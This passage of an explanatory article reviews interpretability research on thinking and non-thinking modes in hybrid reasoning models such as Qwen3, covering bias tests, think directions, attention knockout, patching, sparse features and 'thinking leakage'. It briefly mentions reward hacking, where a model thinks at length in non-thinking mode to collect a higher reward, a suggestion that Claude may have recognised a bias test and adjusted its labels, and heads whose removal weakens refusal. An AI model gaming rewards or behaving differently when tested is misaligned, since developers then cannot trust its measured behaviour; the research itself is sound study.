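| GPT-4.1 and o3 | Two different models | 0.413 | 0.130 | −0.283 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | A prompt to reason step by step | 0.462 | 0.461 | −0.001 |

Only the Claude and Gemini pairs compare the two modes of one model, and their results are very different. Claude's score fell by more than two thirds, while Gemini's small drop could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.44$). The two OpenAI models differ in training as well as thinking, so o3's lower score might have little to do with its reasoning. The Llama pair uses the same weights, but asking a model to reason differs from built-in thinking. The overall drop that Apsel and Jones report, from 0.488 to 0.299, averages these three kinds of comparison, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of thinking.

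Averaged over all four pairs, the drop was largest for the stereotype linking race with guilt. It was close to zero for skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people.

A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens learned word associations in general. It used neutral words that usually appear with negative words, such as "cause" (damage, illness), or with positive ones, such as "restore" (peace, health). The models paired these words with negative and positive terms as expected, and reasoning made no significant difference for any pair or overall ($p = 0.31$). A large effect would probably have been visible, because this test had as many runs as a single stereotype test, and ten of the 15 stereotype tests showed a significant change.

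Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from post-training, which discourages social stereotypes but wouldn't be expected to discourage a link between "cause" and "damage". If so, Claude's result is a good example of deliberation helping a model apply its training. But they didn't examine the reasoning traces, and Claude may instead have recognised a bias test and balanced its labels. They also point out that a lower score on this task doesn't guarantee less bias elsewhere, such as in hiring decisions.

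## What the switch changes inside the network

Turning thinking off in Qwen3 only adds the four-token empty think block to the end of the prompt. In a transformer, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model processes the question identically in both modes, and any difference starts at the block or later.

Researchers look for the difference between the two modes in the residual stream, the vector of activations that each layer reads and adds to at each token. In Qwen3-8B, this vector has 4,096 components and passes through 36 layers. Subtracting the model's average vector in non-thinking mode from its average in thinking mode gives the think direction. Two papers from autumn 2026 use this method but average over different texts, which changes what the direction means.

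### Two ways to define the think direction

In September, Liu and Honavar had the model write its own responses in each mode, with 16 responses to each of 120 competition problems, and averaged the activations over the tokens it generated. In October, Zhu and colleagues used the fixed-text runs described earlier, in which the model processed the same non-thinking responses after each prompt.

Let $p_T$ and $p_N$ be the thinking and non-thinking prompts, and $y_T$ and $y_N$ the texts that the model writes after them. Let $\bar h(p, y)$ be its average vector at one layer as it processes text $y$ after prompt $p$. The own-text and same-text directions are

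$$v_{\text{own}} = \bar h(p_T, y_T) - \bar h(p_N, y_N), \qquad v_{\text{same}} = \bar h(p_T, y_N) - \bar h(p_N, y_N)$$

For the same problems and layer, this means that

$$v_{\text{own}} = v_{\text{same}} + \underbrace{\bar h(p_T, y_T) - \bar h(p_T, y_N)}_{\text{same prompt, different text}}$$

Activations partly encode the words the model is processing. Traces and direct answers use different words, so the own-text averages would differ even if the model ignored the mode signal while processing the text. Only the same-text direction removes this difference, because the response tokens are identical in both runs.

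The own-text direction still reflects part of the switch's total effect, because the switch causes the model to write a trace. But movement along this direction doesn't show that the model has entered a different internal mode, since it may just be processing different words.

Liu and Honavar's results suggest that the wording of the text affects the activations. They added multiples of the direction to layer 20 while the model wrote, then ran the model over the resulting text without adding anything. The text alone moved the activations along the own-text direction, starting from the first layers. Movement along the same-text direction seems to start later. In a version of Qwen3-8B that Zhu and colleagues had trained further, there was none in the first ten layers, and it appeared at layers 12 to 14. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the pattern would make sense if the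 early layers respond mostly to wording.

Using more data doesn't show whether Liu and Honavar's direction reflects only wording. The direction barely changed when they used one response per problem instead of 16 (cosine similarity 0.998), and it stayed close when they used 120 different problems (0.945), so it is not an accident of the sample. But traces and direct answers differ in wording on any set of problems, so a direction that reflected only wording could be just as stable.

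Which part of the text is averaged also matters. As a control, Liu and Honavar built a second direction from only the finished solutions that the model wrote after its traces. In all three models they studied, this direction was longer than the original, so the finished solutions were further from the direct answers than the full thinking responses were. One might have expected the opposite, since a finished solution seems more like a direct answer than a trace does.

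The same-text direction measures how the prompt changes the model's processing of a direct answer, but the change could be different during a real trace. In the thinking condition, Zhu and colleagues placed the answer inside an open think block, where the model would rarely write one. The response also starts two tokens earlier in that condition, although this probably matters little.

### How far apart the two modes are

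Liu and Honavar measured the own-text averages in the unmodified Qwen3-8B at layer 20. The average vector has a length of 72.3 in thinking mode and 77.0 in non-thinking mode, and the angle between the two is 11.31 degrees. The distance between their endpoints, which is the length of the think direction, is 15.43. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\phi$, the squared distance splits into a part from their lengths and a part from the angle:

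$$\|a - b\|^2 = \big(\|a\| - \|b\|\big)^2 + 4\,\|a\|\,\|b\|\,\sin^2(\phi/2)$$

The difference in overall strength contributes about 22 to the squared distance and the angle contributes about 216, or about 91% of the total. The modes therefore differ mainly in the pattern of activations.

The angle between the two averages is only 11 degrees because they share a large common component, but the distance between them is still about a fifth of either one's length. It is hard to tell whether that is a lot without a comparison, such as the angle between the averages for algebra and geometry problems. The angle also includes the effect of the different texts.

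Zhu and colleagues measured a difference that doesn't include the text, by comparing the model's next-token probabilities after the two prompts. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities over all possible next tokens $w$:

$$\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_N) = \sum_w p_T(w) \log \frac{p_T(w)}{p_N(w)}$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_N$ are the next-token probabilities in the two modes, not the prompts. At the first token of the response, the divergence was 17 to 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the openings that thinking mode favours are tens or hundreds of millions of times less likely in non-thinking mode. Over the tokens that followed, the divergence averaged only 0.02 to 0.03 nats, or a typical probability ratio of about 1.02 or 1.03.

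The switch therefore has a very large effect on how a response begins. After that, the two modes make nearly the same predictions when given the same text, so the text already written is probably much of what keeps a response in its mode. The small remaining difference can still matter over thousands of tokens, since one extra "wait" can change the approach the model takes to a problem.

### The heads that read the empty think block

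Information from the empty think block can reach the rest of the response only through attention. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on a weighted mix of information from those tokens. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads. For each one, Zhu and colleagues added up the weight on the block's four tokens and averaged it over the first 2,048 tokens of each response. About 91% of the heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention, and only seven gave it 10% or more. The two highest shares were 64%, in a head in layer 4, and 25%, in a head in layer 18.

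A high weight doesn't prove that a head passes on anything important, so the team cut the connection and measured what changed. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that a head at response token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$, and let $B$ be the four tokens of the block. This intervention, called attention knockout, sets the weights on the block to zero and rescales the others so that they still add up to 1:

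$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \in B \\[4pt] \dfrac{a_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k \in B} a_{ik}} & \text{if } j \notin B \end{cases}$$

The block stays in the prompt, but the selected heads can no longer use it while the model processes the response. If $\bar h_X$ is the average vector after the intervention and $\bar h_N$ is the average in ordinary non-thinking mode, the movement towards thinking mode is

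$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \bar h_X - \bar h_N,\; v_{\text{same}} \rangle}{\|v_{\text{same}}\|^2}$$

Ordinary non-thinking mode has $\alpha = 0$ and thinking mode has $\alpha = 1$. A second measure uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. With $p_X$ as the next-token probabilities after the intervention, it is the share of the divergence between the modes that the intervention removes:

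$$R_{\text{KL}} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_X)}{\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_N)}$$

Each cell of the table gives $\alpha$, with $R_{\text{KL}}$ in brackets:

| Change to non-thinking mode | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the block from the prompt | 1.03 (93%) | 1.11 (88%) | 1.08 (92%) |
| Cut attention to the block in all heads | 1.11 (89%) | 1.17 (85%) | 1.13 (90%) |
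| Cut it in the 5% of heads that attend to it most | 0.78 (72%) | 0.88 (74%) | 0.66 (77%) |
| Cut it in a random 5% of heads | 0.03 (3%) | 0.04 (6%) | 0.02 (3%) |
| Cut it in the 1% of heads that attend to it most | 0.59 (53%) | 0.56 (42%) | 0.11 (25%) |
| Cut it in a random 1% of heads | 0.00 (0%) | 0.00 (1%) | 0.00 (0%) |

In Qwen3-8B, cutting attention to the block in the top 5% of heads (58 heads) moved the model 0.78 of the way to thinking mode, while cutting it in random heads moved it 0.03. Fewer than 58 heads must be responsible for the 0.78, because Zhu and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at layer 18 and heads in later layers can't affect it. The signal is less concentrated in the smallest model, where the top 1% of heads accounts for only 0.11.

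The random heads are a weak control because most heads hardly attend to the block, so cutting that attention was bound to change very little. A stronger control would remove the same amount of attention to other tokens in the same 58 heads. Still, general damage to those heads would be unlikely to bring the model's predictions 72% closer to those of thinking mode. The team also chose the heads by their attention alone, before seeing what the knockout did, so they didn't pick the ones that gave the best result.

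In the first row, deleting the block leaves a prompt with no think tag, yet the model's activations move as far along the think direction as they do in thinking mode. The opening think tag therefore seems to add little. By default, Qwen3 appears to be close to thinking mode unless a closed block moves it away. This fits its training, since the flagships were trained to reason before they were trained to answer directly.

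The knockout accounts for the small difference that persists later in a response, but not for the large difference at the start. The model predicts the first token while processing the last token of the block, where the intervention doesn't apply, so Zhu and colleagues left the first token out of $R_{\text{KL}}$. The model also processed existing text instead of generating its own, so the result doesn't show that cutting these connections would make it write a reasoning trace.

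These heads may affect refusal as well as the style of an answer. In their safety experiment on Qwen3-4B, Yan and colleagues also found heads that focus on the empty block, and disabling them weakened the model's internal refusal signal. It isn't clear how much the two sets of heads overlap.

### A patch that copies identical activations

Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with those from another to test what they cause. Senthil Kumar used it to test whether the changed results on IFEval arise while the model processes the prompt, before it writes anything. He patched four Qwen3 models, from 1.7B to 14B, on 215 instructions that a model followed in only one mode. Of these, 59 were Planning instructions, such as a minimum word count, followed only with thinking on, and 156 were Precision instructions, such as a ban on commas, followed only with thinking off.

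For each item, Senthil Kumar saved the model's activations on the prompt from the successful mode. He then ran the model on the prompt from the failing mode, replaced either the attention output or the feed-forward output of one layer with the saved version, and let the model write a new response. He repeated this for both outputs in every layer. At least one of these replacements made the model follow the instruction in 52% of the Precision items, but in only 31% of the Planning items. He takes this as a sign that the information needed for Precision instructions is more often available in the prompt's activations, while Planning depends more on computation during the trace.

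The patch couldn't have transferred any such information about the mode. Let the thinking prompt consist of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The non-thinking prompt is the same $n$ tokens followed by the four tokens of the empty block. Because attention looks only backwards, the activations at layer $l$ and token $i$ are a function of the tokens up to $i$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

For every $i \le n$, the function and its inputs are the same in both modes, so the activations are also the same. In the prompt, only the four tokens in the block have activations that could carry information about the mode.

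The paper's appendices confirm that the patch left those four out. One prints both prompts and shows that the non-thinking prompt begins with the entire thinking prompt. It also reports that the user's text starts at the same position in both modes for all 541 IFEval prompts. Another explains that the patch copies activations only up to the length of the shorter prompt, $n$. Senthil Kumar presents the alignment as a safeguard because it ensures that each activation replaces one for the corresponding token. But because the prompts are identical up to that length, the patch replaces every activation with itself, apart from rounding.

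With exact arithmetic and greedy decoding, the patched run would repeat the original failure every time, and the restoration rate would be zero. The actual rates are well above zero, but they hardly depend on which part of the network he patched. These are the average percentages of patches that restored an item:

| Model | Planning: attention | Planning: feed-forward | Planning: whole layer | Precision: attention | Precision: feed-forward | Precision: whole layer |
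|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.2 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 37.4 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 44.4 |

If the patches carried real information, replacing a whole layer's output should usually do more than replacing one part of it. The gap between Planning and Precision was also roughly the same in early and late layers. When any patch restored an item, more than three quarters of the patches did. Success therefore depended mostly on the item and very little on where the patch went, as one would expect if rerunning the model often changed the answer.

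Such differences between runs are common, as Nie and colleagues' results on two graphics processors showed. The patching experiment used 16-bit arithmetic, and processing prompts of different lengths can change the rounding in the last digits. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model chooses and everything after it. The original failures may also have come from a run with slightly different software settings.

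Variation between repeated runs could also explain why Precision items recovered more often. These items failed in thinking mode, where each new response began with a new trace, so a tiny difference between runs had many more tokens in which to change the text. Planning items failed in non-thinking mode, where the response is usually shorter. A single comma can also decide whether a Precision item passes, so a slight rewording may be enough to fix it.

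The paper does not report a control in which the failing mode is run again with no patch. If the restoration rates stayed the same without the patch, the experiment would not show where the modes store information. It would show that between 31% and 59% of the Precision failures, depending on the model, pass when repeated in the same mode, so thinking would be responsible for fewer of the changed results than the raw counts suggest.

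### Circuits with thinking on and off

Knockout tests the paths from one small part of the prompt, while circuit analysis searches the whole network for the connections that matter most for a given output. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) applied circuit analysis to Qwen3-8B in *Thinking Sparks!*, a larger study of how training changes attention heads.

They treated each attention head and feed-forward network as a node, and each path from one node to a later one as an edge. They then compared a clean input with a corrupted one. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of node $u$ on the two inputs, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

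$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

Here $L$ measures how much the model's predictions change, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of node $v$. Averaging the gradient over $m$ steps between the corrupted and clean inputs gives a better estimate than computing it at a single point. An edge scores highly if its signal differs between the two inputs and if the output is sensitive to that difference. The team kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges and then removed the weaker ones.

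Park and colleagues found no attention heads that belonged only to the thinking circuit. It largely overlapped with the non-thinking circuit, which contained many additional heads. They conclude that the model has no dedicated thinking heads, and that non-thinking mode recruits extra heads to make up for the missing trace. To test the extra heads, they disabled between five and ten of them, or halved their output:

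| Setting | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 80.0 | 73.3 | 89.1 | 63.1 | 93.8 |
| Thinking off | 30.0 | 13.3 | 67.4 | 44.9 | 81.4 |
| Thinking off, extra heads disabled | 36.6 | 20.0 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 83.6 |
| Thinking off, extra heads halved | 20.0 | 23.3 | 56.6 | 51.0 | 81.8 |

Park and colleagues suggest that disabling the heads removes redundant activity and helps the model on single attempts. But the gain on each AIME test is two problems out of 30, which could easily be due to chance, and the AMC score fell by 6 points. When they allowed up to 64 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the unaltered model did slightly better than both altered versions. These results don't clearly show whether the extra heads help or hurt.

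The number of heads in a circuit is also a fragile measure because it depends on the cutoff and the inputs. More heads pass the cutoff if importance is spread evenly over many edges than if it is concentrated in a few. The examples in the paper contrast openings typical of reasoning, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with openings typical of a direct answer. A head could therefore enter the circuit because it responds to that wording, and the same problem affects the own-text direction.

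The knockout results suggest another explanation for the extra heads. Thinking mode has no empty block, so heads that mainly respond to the block could appear only in the non-thinking circuit. They would then help keep the model in non-thinking mode rather than compensate for the missing trace. Disabling them might raise scores by moving the model towards thinking mode. This would be easy to check by comparing the heads in the two studies. Under either explanation, both studies are consistent with the modes sharing most of their mechanisms.

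### Sparse features

A single activation vector mixes many kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by learning a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilding each vector from only a few of them. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, published in August, used this method to compare the two modes. With features $d_i$, activation strengths $z_i$ and a constant vector $b$, their autoencoders approximate the residual stream vector $x$ as

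$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{65{,}536} z_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with at most 20 of the } z_i \text{ nonzero}$$

Training adjusts the dictionary to minimize the squared error of this approximation. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the tokens on which it is most active.

Cheng and colleagues studied layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics problems. The strongest feature in thinking mode, number 4416, was active during trial calculations and on phrases such as "let's see". The strongest in non-thinking mode, number 10770, was active on mathematical notation and formatting. They also took the 100 strongest activations in each mode at each level of difficulty, and counted how many came from these features:

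| Difficulty | Problems | Thinking: from feature 4416 | Non-thinking: from feature 10770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 82% | 37% |
| Medium | 60 | 96% | 83% |
| Hard | 503 | 100% | 100% |

They conclude that thinking mode uses a stable pathway regardless of difficulty, while non-thinking mode uses different features for different tasks. But the hard set is also more than 12 times the size of the easy one. With more text, an activation has to be higher to reach the top 100, and the feature with the highest peaks will tend to account for more of those 100 activations. The difference in size could therefore produce the trend even if difficulty had no effect.

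The study has deeper problems as a comparison of modes. The model has no native switch, so Cheng and colleagues forced its think block to stay empty, and the unfamiliar prompt may itself have changed the activations. The text also differs between the two conditions, with more phrases like "let's see" in traces and more notation in direct answers, so features for each would stand out even if the model processed both texts the same way.

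The team also trained a separate autoencoder for each mode, on 108 million tokens of thinking text and 65 million of non-thinking text, with different batch sizes and numbers of passes through the data. Feature 4416 in one autoencoder therefore doesn't correspond to feature 4416 in the other. The average strength of the top 20 features was about 9.0 in thinking mode and 11.7 in non-thinking mode, but that gap could come from how the autoencoders learned rather than from the model.

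An intervention gives somewhat better evidence that the features matter. Cheng and colleagues suppressed each of the three strongest thinking features, one at a time, while the model wrote its trace. Suppressing feature 4416 reduced expressions such as "wait" and "let me" by about 19 per 1,000 tokens, while suppressing feature 28634 increased them by 34. Under all three interventions, the model used much less mathematical notation and almost never put its final answer in a box.

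These failures may not be specific to reasoning, because removing any very active feature might disrupt the text in a similar way. Suppressing feature 28634 made the output about 5.5 times as long, and the ratio of distinct words to total words fell by 63%. Cheng and colleagues treat that fall as a sign of repetition, but the ratio tends to fall as any text gets longer. If the longer outputs had used no more distinct words than the originals, the ratio would have fallen by about 82%.

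Park and colleagues cite a warning that features chosen by contrasting reasoning with other text may track the vocabulary of reasoning rather than reasoning itself. Zhu and colleagues' method of holding the text fixed would also help with this problem. If researchers used one autoencoder for both modes and put the same response after each prompt, any change in a feature would come from the switch and not from different words.

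## When training in non-thinking mode reuses thinking behaviour

Developers sometimes train a hybrid model further in non-thinking mode, hoping for better answers without a thinking trace. When Liu and Honavar did this to Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, its non-thinking accuracy on competition problems rose from 17.8% to 47.2%. Before the extra training, the model already scored 55.7% on those problems in thinking mode, so the training may not have taught it new ways to solve problems. It may only have led the model to reason in its non-thinking answers as it already did in its traces.

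The second possibility is thinking leakage, a gain from training in non-thinking mode that comes from reusing behaviour the model already had in thinking mode. The model gives more correct answers in either case, but the two possibilities differ in whether the training taught it a new ability.

Some training methods encourage leakage by giving a higher reward for correct answers without thinking. A model can then start its response in non-thinking mode, think at length anyway and get the higher reward. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) treats this as reward hacking, meaning the model earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted. The two main experiments on leakage had no such bonus, so any leakage in them needs another explanation.

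### Four outcomes instead of two

Liu and Honavar trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B in non-thinking mode with three methods:

- In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above their group's average.
- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates long reasoning traces from a public dataset. Leakage is least surprising here, because the training examples are themselves traces.
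- In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes an answer while a frozen copy of it, which can see a reference solution, predicts each next token. Training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's.

The test had 120 problems, 30 from each of two years of AIME and two 2025 editions of HMMT, another American competition. The models answered each problem 16 times.

To separate leakage from other changes, they measured "engagement", the average position of the non-thinking activations at layer 20 along the think direction, which they took from each mode's own text. Engagement is 0 for the original model's non-thinking mode and 1 for its thinking mode. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's engagement to about 0.66, while its average thinking activations moved by only 10% of the original gap between the modes.

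Let $Y(\theta, \pi)$ be the non-thinking accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ and engagement $\pi$, with 0 for the original value and 1 for the value after training. Qwen3-8B after 500 steps of reinforcement learning has these four outcomes:

| | Original engagement | Engagement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | $Y_{0,0} = 0.178$ | $Y_{0,1} = 0.273$ |
| Trained weights | $Y_{1,0} = 0.349$ | $Y_{1,1} = 0.472$ |

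Ordinary test runs give $Y_{0,0}$ and $Y_{1,1}$. The other two need steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. If $v$ is the think direction, $h_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, and $\Delta\pi$ is the distance that training moved the model along $v$, the two interventions are

$$\text{original model: } h_t \leftarrow h_t + \Delta\pi\, v, \qquad \text{trained model: } h_t \leftarrow h_t - \Delta\pi\, v$$

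The leakage ratio is the share of the gain that disappears when steering returns the trained model to its original engagement:

$$\lambda = \frac{Y_{1,1} - Y_{1,0}}{Y_{1,1} - Y_{0,0}} = \frac{0.472 - 0.349}{0.472 - 0.178} = \frac{0.123}{0.294} \approx 42\%$$

The share is smaller when calculated from the original model, because steering that model forward by the same distance adds only 9.5 points, or 32% of the gain. The split depends on the order of the changes, as it does with weights and mode, but only mildly here. The two routes differed by an average of 2.6 points over 15 checkpoints.

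### Steering the original model forward

Liu and Honavar also steered the original models much more strongly. Steering by the full gap between the modes raised Qwen3-8B's non-thinking accuracy to 33.5%, and steering by twice that gap raised it to 45.1%. Across the three models, the best gain from steering was between 92% and 110% of the best trained checkpoint's gain.

The conclusion that one direction reproduces most of the gain from training holds only with a push about three times as large as the one training gave Qwen3-8B. A push equal to the one from training yields about a third of the gain, so the experiment shows that the direction can produce most of the gain but not how much it contributed during training.

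The hard-steered model averaged 14,587 tokens per response, compared with 9,293 for the trained checkpoint, and used reflective words 1.5 times as often. Training seems to have taught the model to reason more efficiently.

Steering the trained checkpoint raised its accuracy further, from 47.2% to 55.3%, almost exactly the original model's score in thinking mode. Stronger steering lowered accuracy again. This pattern would be expected if training had moved the model part of the way to its thinking mode and steering had moved it the rest of the way.

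### Steering the trained models back

Nine of the 15 trained checkpoints had both improved and moved towards thinking mode. These are their accuracies, as percentages:

| Model and training | Original | Trained | Steered back | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning, 200 steps | 17.8 | 44.7 | 31.5 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 17.8 | 47.2 | 34.9 | 42% |
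| Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 17.8 | 41.7 | 26.7 | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 17.8 | 33.1 | 21.0 | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning, 200 steps | 16.0 | 41.4 | 28.4 | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning, 450 steps | 16.0 | 44.5 | 31.2 | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 16.0 | 40.8 | 26.1 | 59% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, reinforcement learning, 200 steps | 18.0 | 30.4 | 24.3 | 49% |
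| MiniCPM4.1-8B, reinforcement learning, 500 steps | 18.0 | 43.6 | 30.4 | 52% |

The ratios run from 42% to 79%. A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a lot of leakage. The self-distilled Qwen3-8B lost 12.1 points when steered back, and the one trained with 500 steps of reinforcement learning lost 12.3. The self-distilled model has the higher ratio because its total gain was only about half as large.

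Steering can also lower accuracy simply by disrupting the model, so Liu and Honavar repeated the procedure with random directions. Accuracy barely moved, falling from 47.2% to 45.5% in Qwen3-8B and rising from 43.6% to 44.9% in MiniCPM. This sounds like strong evidence that the think direction is special, but for the Qwen models the control is close to empty. The procedure subtracts whatever shift training caused along the chosen direction, and in Qwen3-8B the shift along a random direction was about a sixtieth of the shift along the think direction. The test was little more than a second run of the same checkpoint. (It does give a useful idea of the noise, which is one or two points.)

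MiniCPM provides a better control because training had moved it a fair distance along the control direction built from finished solutions. That shift was about half the size of the one along the think direction, and subtracting it left accuracy at 45.1%. Subtracting a random vector as long as the think-direction shift would have been a more direct test for all three models.

Steering raised the share of the self-distilled Qwen3-8B's responses that got stuck in repetition from 4.8% to 28.2%, well above the original model's 7.9%. The 79% at the top of the range therefore probably includes some plain disruption. In the model trained with 500 steps of reinforcement learning, the share rose only from 2.2% to 4.5%. Among responses that ended normally, steering back still caused 91% of the full loss in accuracy, which suggests that repetition isn't the main cause of the loss.

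Training had made two MiniCPM checkpoints worse and moved them away from thinking mode. The same procedure pushes these checkpoints back towards thinking mode, and it raised the accuracy of both by 1.7 points. That gain is no larger than the noise in the random control, but doubling the push raised the gains to 3.9 and 3.0 points, which general damage to the model is unlikely to explain.

The ratio also depends on the method used to restore the original engagement. When Liu and Honavar fixed the position along the think direction at every token, accuracy over all 15 checkpoints fell by an average of 6.4 points, compared with 7.8 when they subtracted a constant. The figures are best read as a rough estimate of around half for reinforcement learning.

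### Longer and more reflective answers

In October, Zhu and colleagues studied the same question using only reinforcement learning, on three sizes of Qwen3. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and gave no credit for length or reflection. They tested the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and Qwen3-8B's non-thinking accuracy rose from 17% to 43%.

One of their measures uses the original model as a judge. For a response $y$, it compares the probability of each token after the thinking prompt $p_T$ with its probability after the non-thinking prompt $p_N$:

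$$s(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(y_i \mid p_T,\, y_1 \dots y_{i-1})}{P(y_i \mid p_N,\, y_1 \dots y_{i-1})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $P$ is the probability the original model assigns to a token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The think win rate is the chance that a response from the trained model scores higher than one the original model wrote in non-thinking mode. Before training, it is 50% by definition.

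| Change during training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2,700 → 7,200 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,500 → 4,700 |
| Reflective words per response | 1.3 → 13.0 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.2 → 3.3 |
| Think win rate | 50% → 94% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 84% |
| Movement along the think direction | 0 → 0.56 | 0 → 0.40 | 0 → 0.21 |

All four measures moved towards thinking mode at every model size. But the new responses were not equivalent to thinking traces, despite a win rate of 94%. In thinking mode, the original models wrote 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per response and used 120 to 130 reflective words. Even relative to length, the trained Qwen3-8B used reflective words only about a quarter as often. The activations also changed as much at right angles to the think direction as along it.

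Training could make a model's answers longer and more reflective by teaching it a new method that only resembles its old thinking traces. Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened on the model's weights and activations.

### A think block closed but never opened

Reinforcement learning changes the weights from $W_0$ to $W_0 + \Delta W$. Zhu and colleagues exaggerated the change by running Qwen3-8B with weights $W_0 + c\,\Delta W$, with no further training. If the update points towards thinking mode, a larger $c$ should bring out more thinking behaviour. These are the non-thinking results for the update after 67 training steps:

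| Scaling factor $c$ | Accuracy | Responses with a closing think tag | Average tokens | Responses that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8% | 0% | 7,700 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 57.2% | 6.1% | 10,500 | 97% |
| 2 | 69.4% | 19.4% | 14,200 | 90% |
| 3 | 72.2% | 50.6% | 19,200 | 82% |
| 4 | 61.1% | 53.9% | 24,700 | 59% |
| 5 | 41.7% | 40.6% | 28,400 | 34% |

In the second column of results, the model with the exaggerated update often wrote a closing think tag without having opened a think block, even though the non-thinking prompt had already closed the block and the reward didn't require a closing tag. The original model never wrote one in 1,260 non-thinking responses.

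The model also put the tag in about the same place as it does in real thinking mode. Across all the scaled models, 443 responses contained the tag, each exactly once, at a median position 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in thinking mode. After the tag, the model usually restarted with "To solve the problem, we are given", its most common opening for a final answer in thinking mode. It is hard to see why a newly learned method of solving problems would include this habit.

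The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. No scaled model beat the 74% that the original model scored in thinking mode, which is consistent with thinking mode setting an upper limit on accuracy. But as $c$ grows, more responses reach the limit of 32,768 tokens, and that alone would eventually lower accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also compared the scaling factors on the same 90 problems they used for the reported results, so the peak of 72.2% is the highest of several scores rather than a separate test of the best factor.

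A model with exaggerated weights differs from the trained model ($c = 1$), which wrote no closing tags. Scaling may resemble longer training, since *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most weights change roughly in a straight line during this kind of reinforcement learning. However, that finding covers the steps of actual training runs, and the larger factors go far beyond them.

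Stray tags can also appear without scaling. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* reports closing tags in up to 69.9% of non-thinking responses after self-distillation from a copy in thinking mode. Ordinary reinforcement learning again produced none.

### Exchanging eight dimensions

Zhu and colleagues swapped a small part of the trained Qwen3-8B's activations with the original model's. They first built an eight-dimensional subspace for each layer by running the original model over the same text in both modes. One dimension is the average difference between the modes, and the other seven capture as much as possible of how that difference varies from token to token.

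One model then writes a response while the other processes the same tokens alongside it. If the columns of $Q_l$ span the subspace at layer $l$, the exchange is

$$h_{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_{\text{target}} + Q_l Q_l^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

The target is the model that generates the text. The formula replaces the target's activations inside the subspace with the source's and leaves the other 4,088 dimensions unchanged. The team applied the formula at every token in every layer except the last.

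The original model's accuracy was 0.189 and the trained model's was 0.411, a gain of 0.222. When the trained model wrote with the original's values in the eight dimensions, its accuracy fell to 0.244, a loss of 0.167, or 75% of the gain. Average length fell from 7,000 to 4,200 tokens, and reflective words fell from 13.0 to 3.9 per response.

The reverse exchange, which gave the original model the trained values, raised its accuracy from 0.189 to 0.300. This was only half of the gain, so the rest of the trained weights matter as well.

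For comparison, the team also restored the eight dimensions in which the non-thinking activations vary most, which removed 22% of the gain, and eight random dimensions, which removed none. Training had added 40 correct answers. Restoring the think subspace removed 30 (75%), compared with 9 for the high-variance dimensions. That difference of 21 answers is unlikely to be luck, but the 75% is a rough figure because each condition had only 180 responses.

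*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described a risk of exchanging a subspace between two runs. Suppose one direction differs between the runs but doesn't affect the output, while another would affect the output but doesn't differ. A patch along the sum of the two can carry the difference from the first into the second and activate a pathway that was dormant in both runs. The patch itself then produces the change in output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the patch is no larger than natural differences in activations, and also cites a reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

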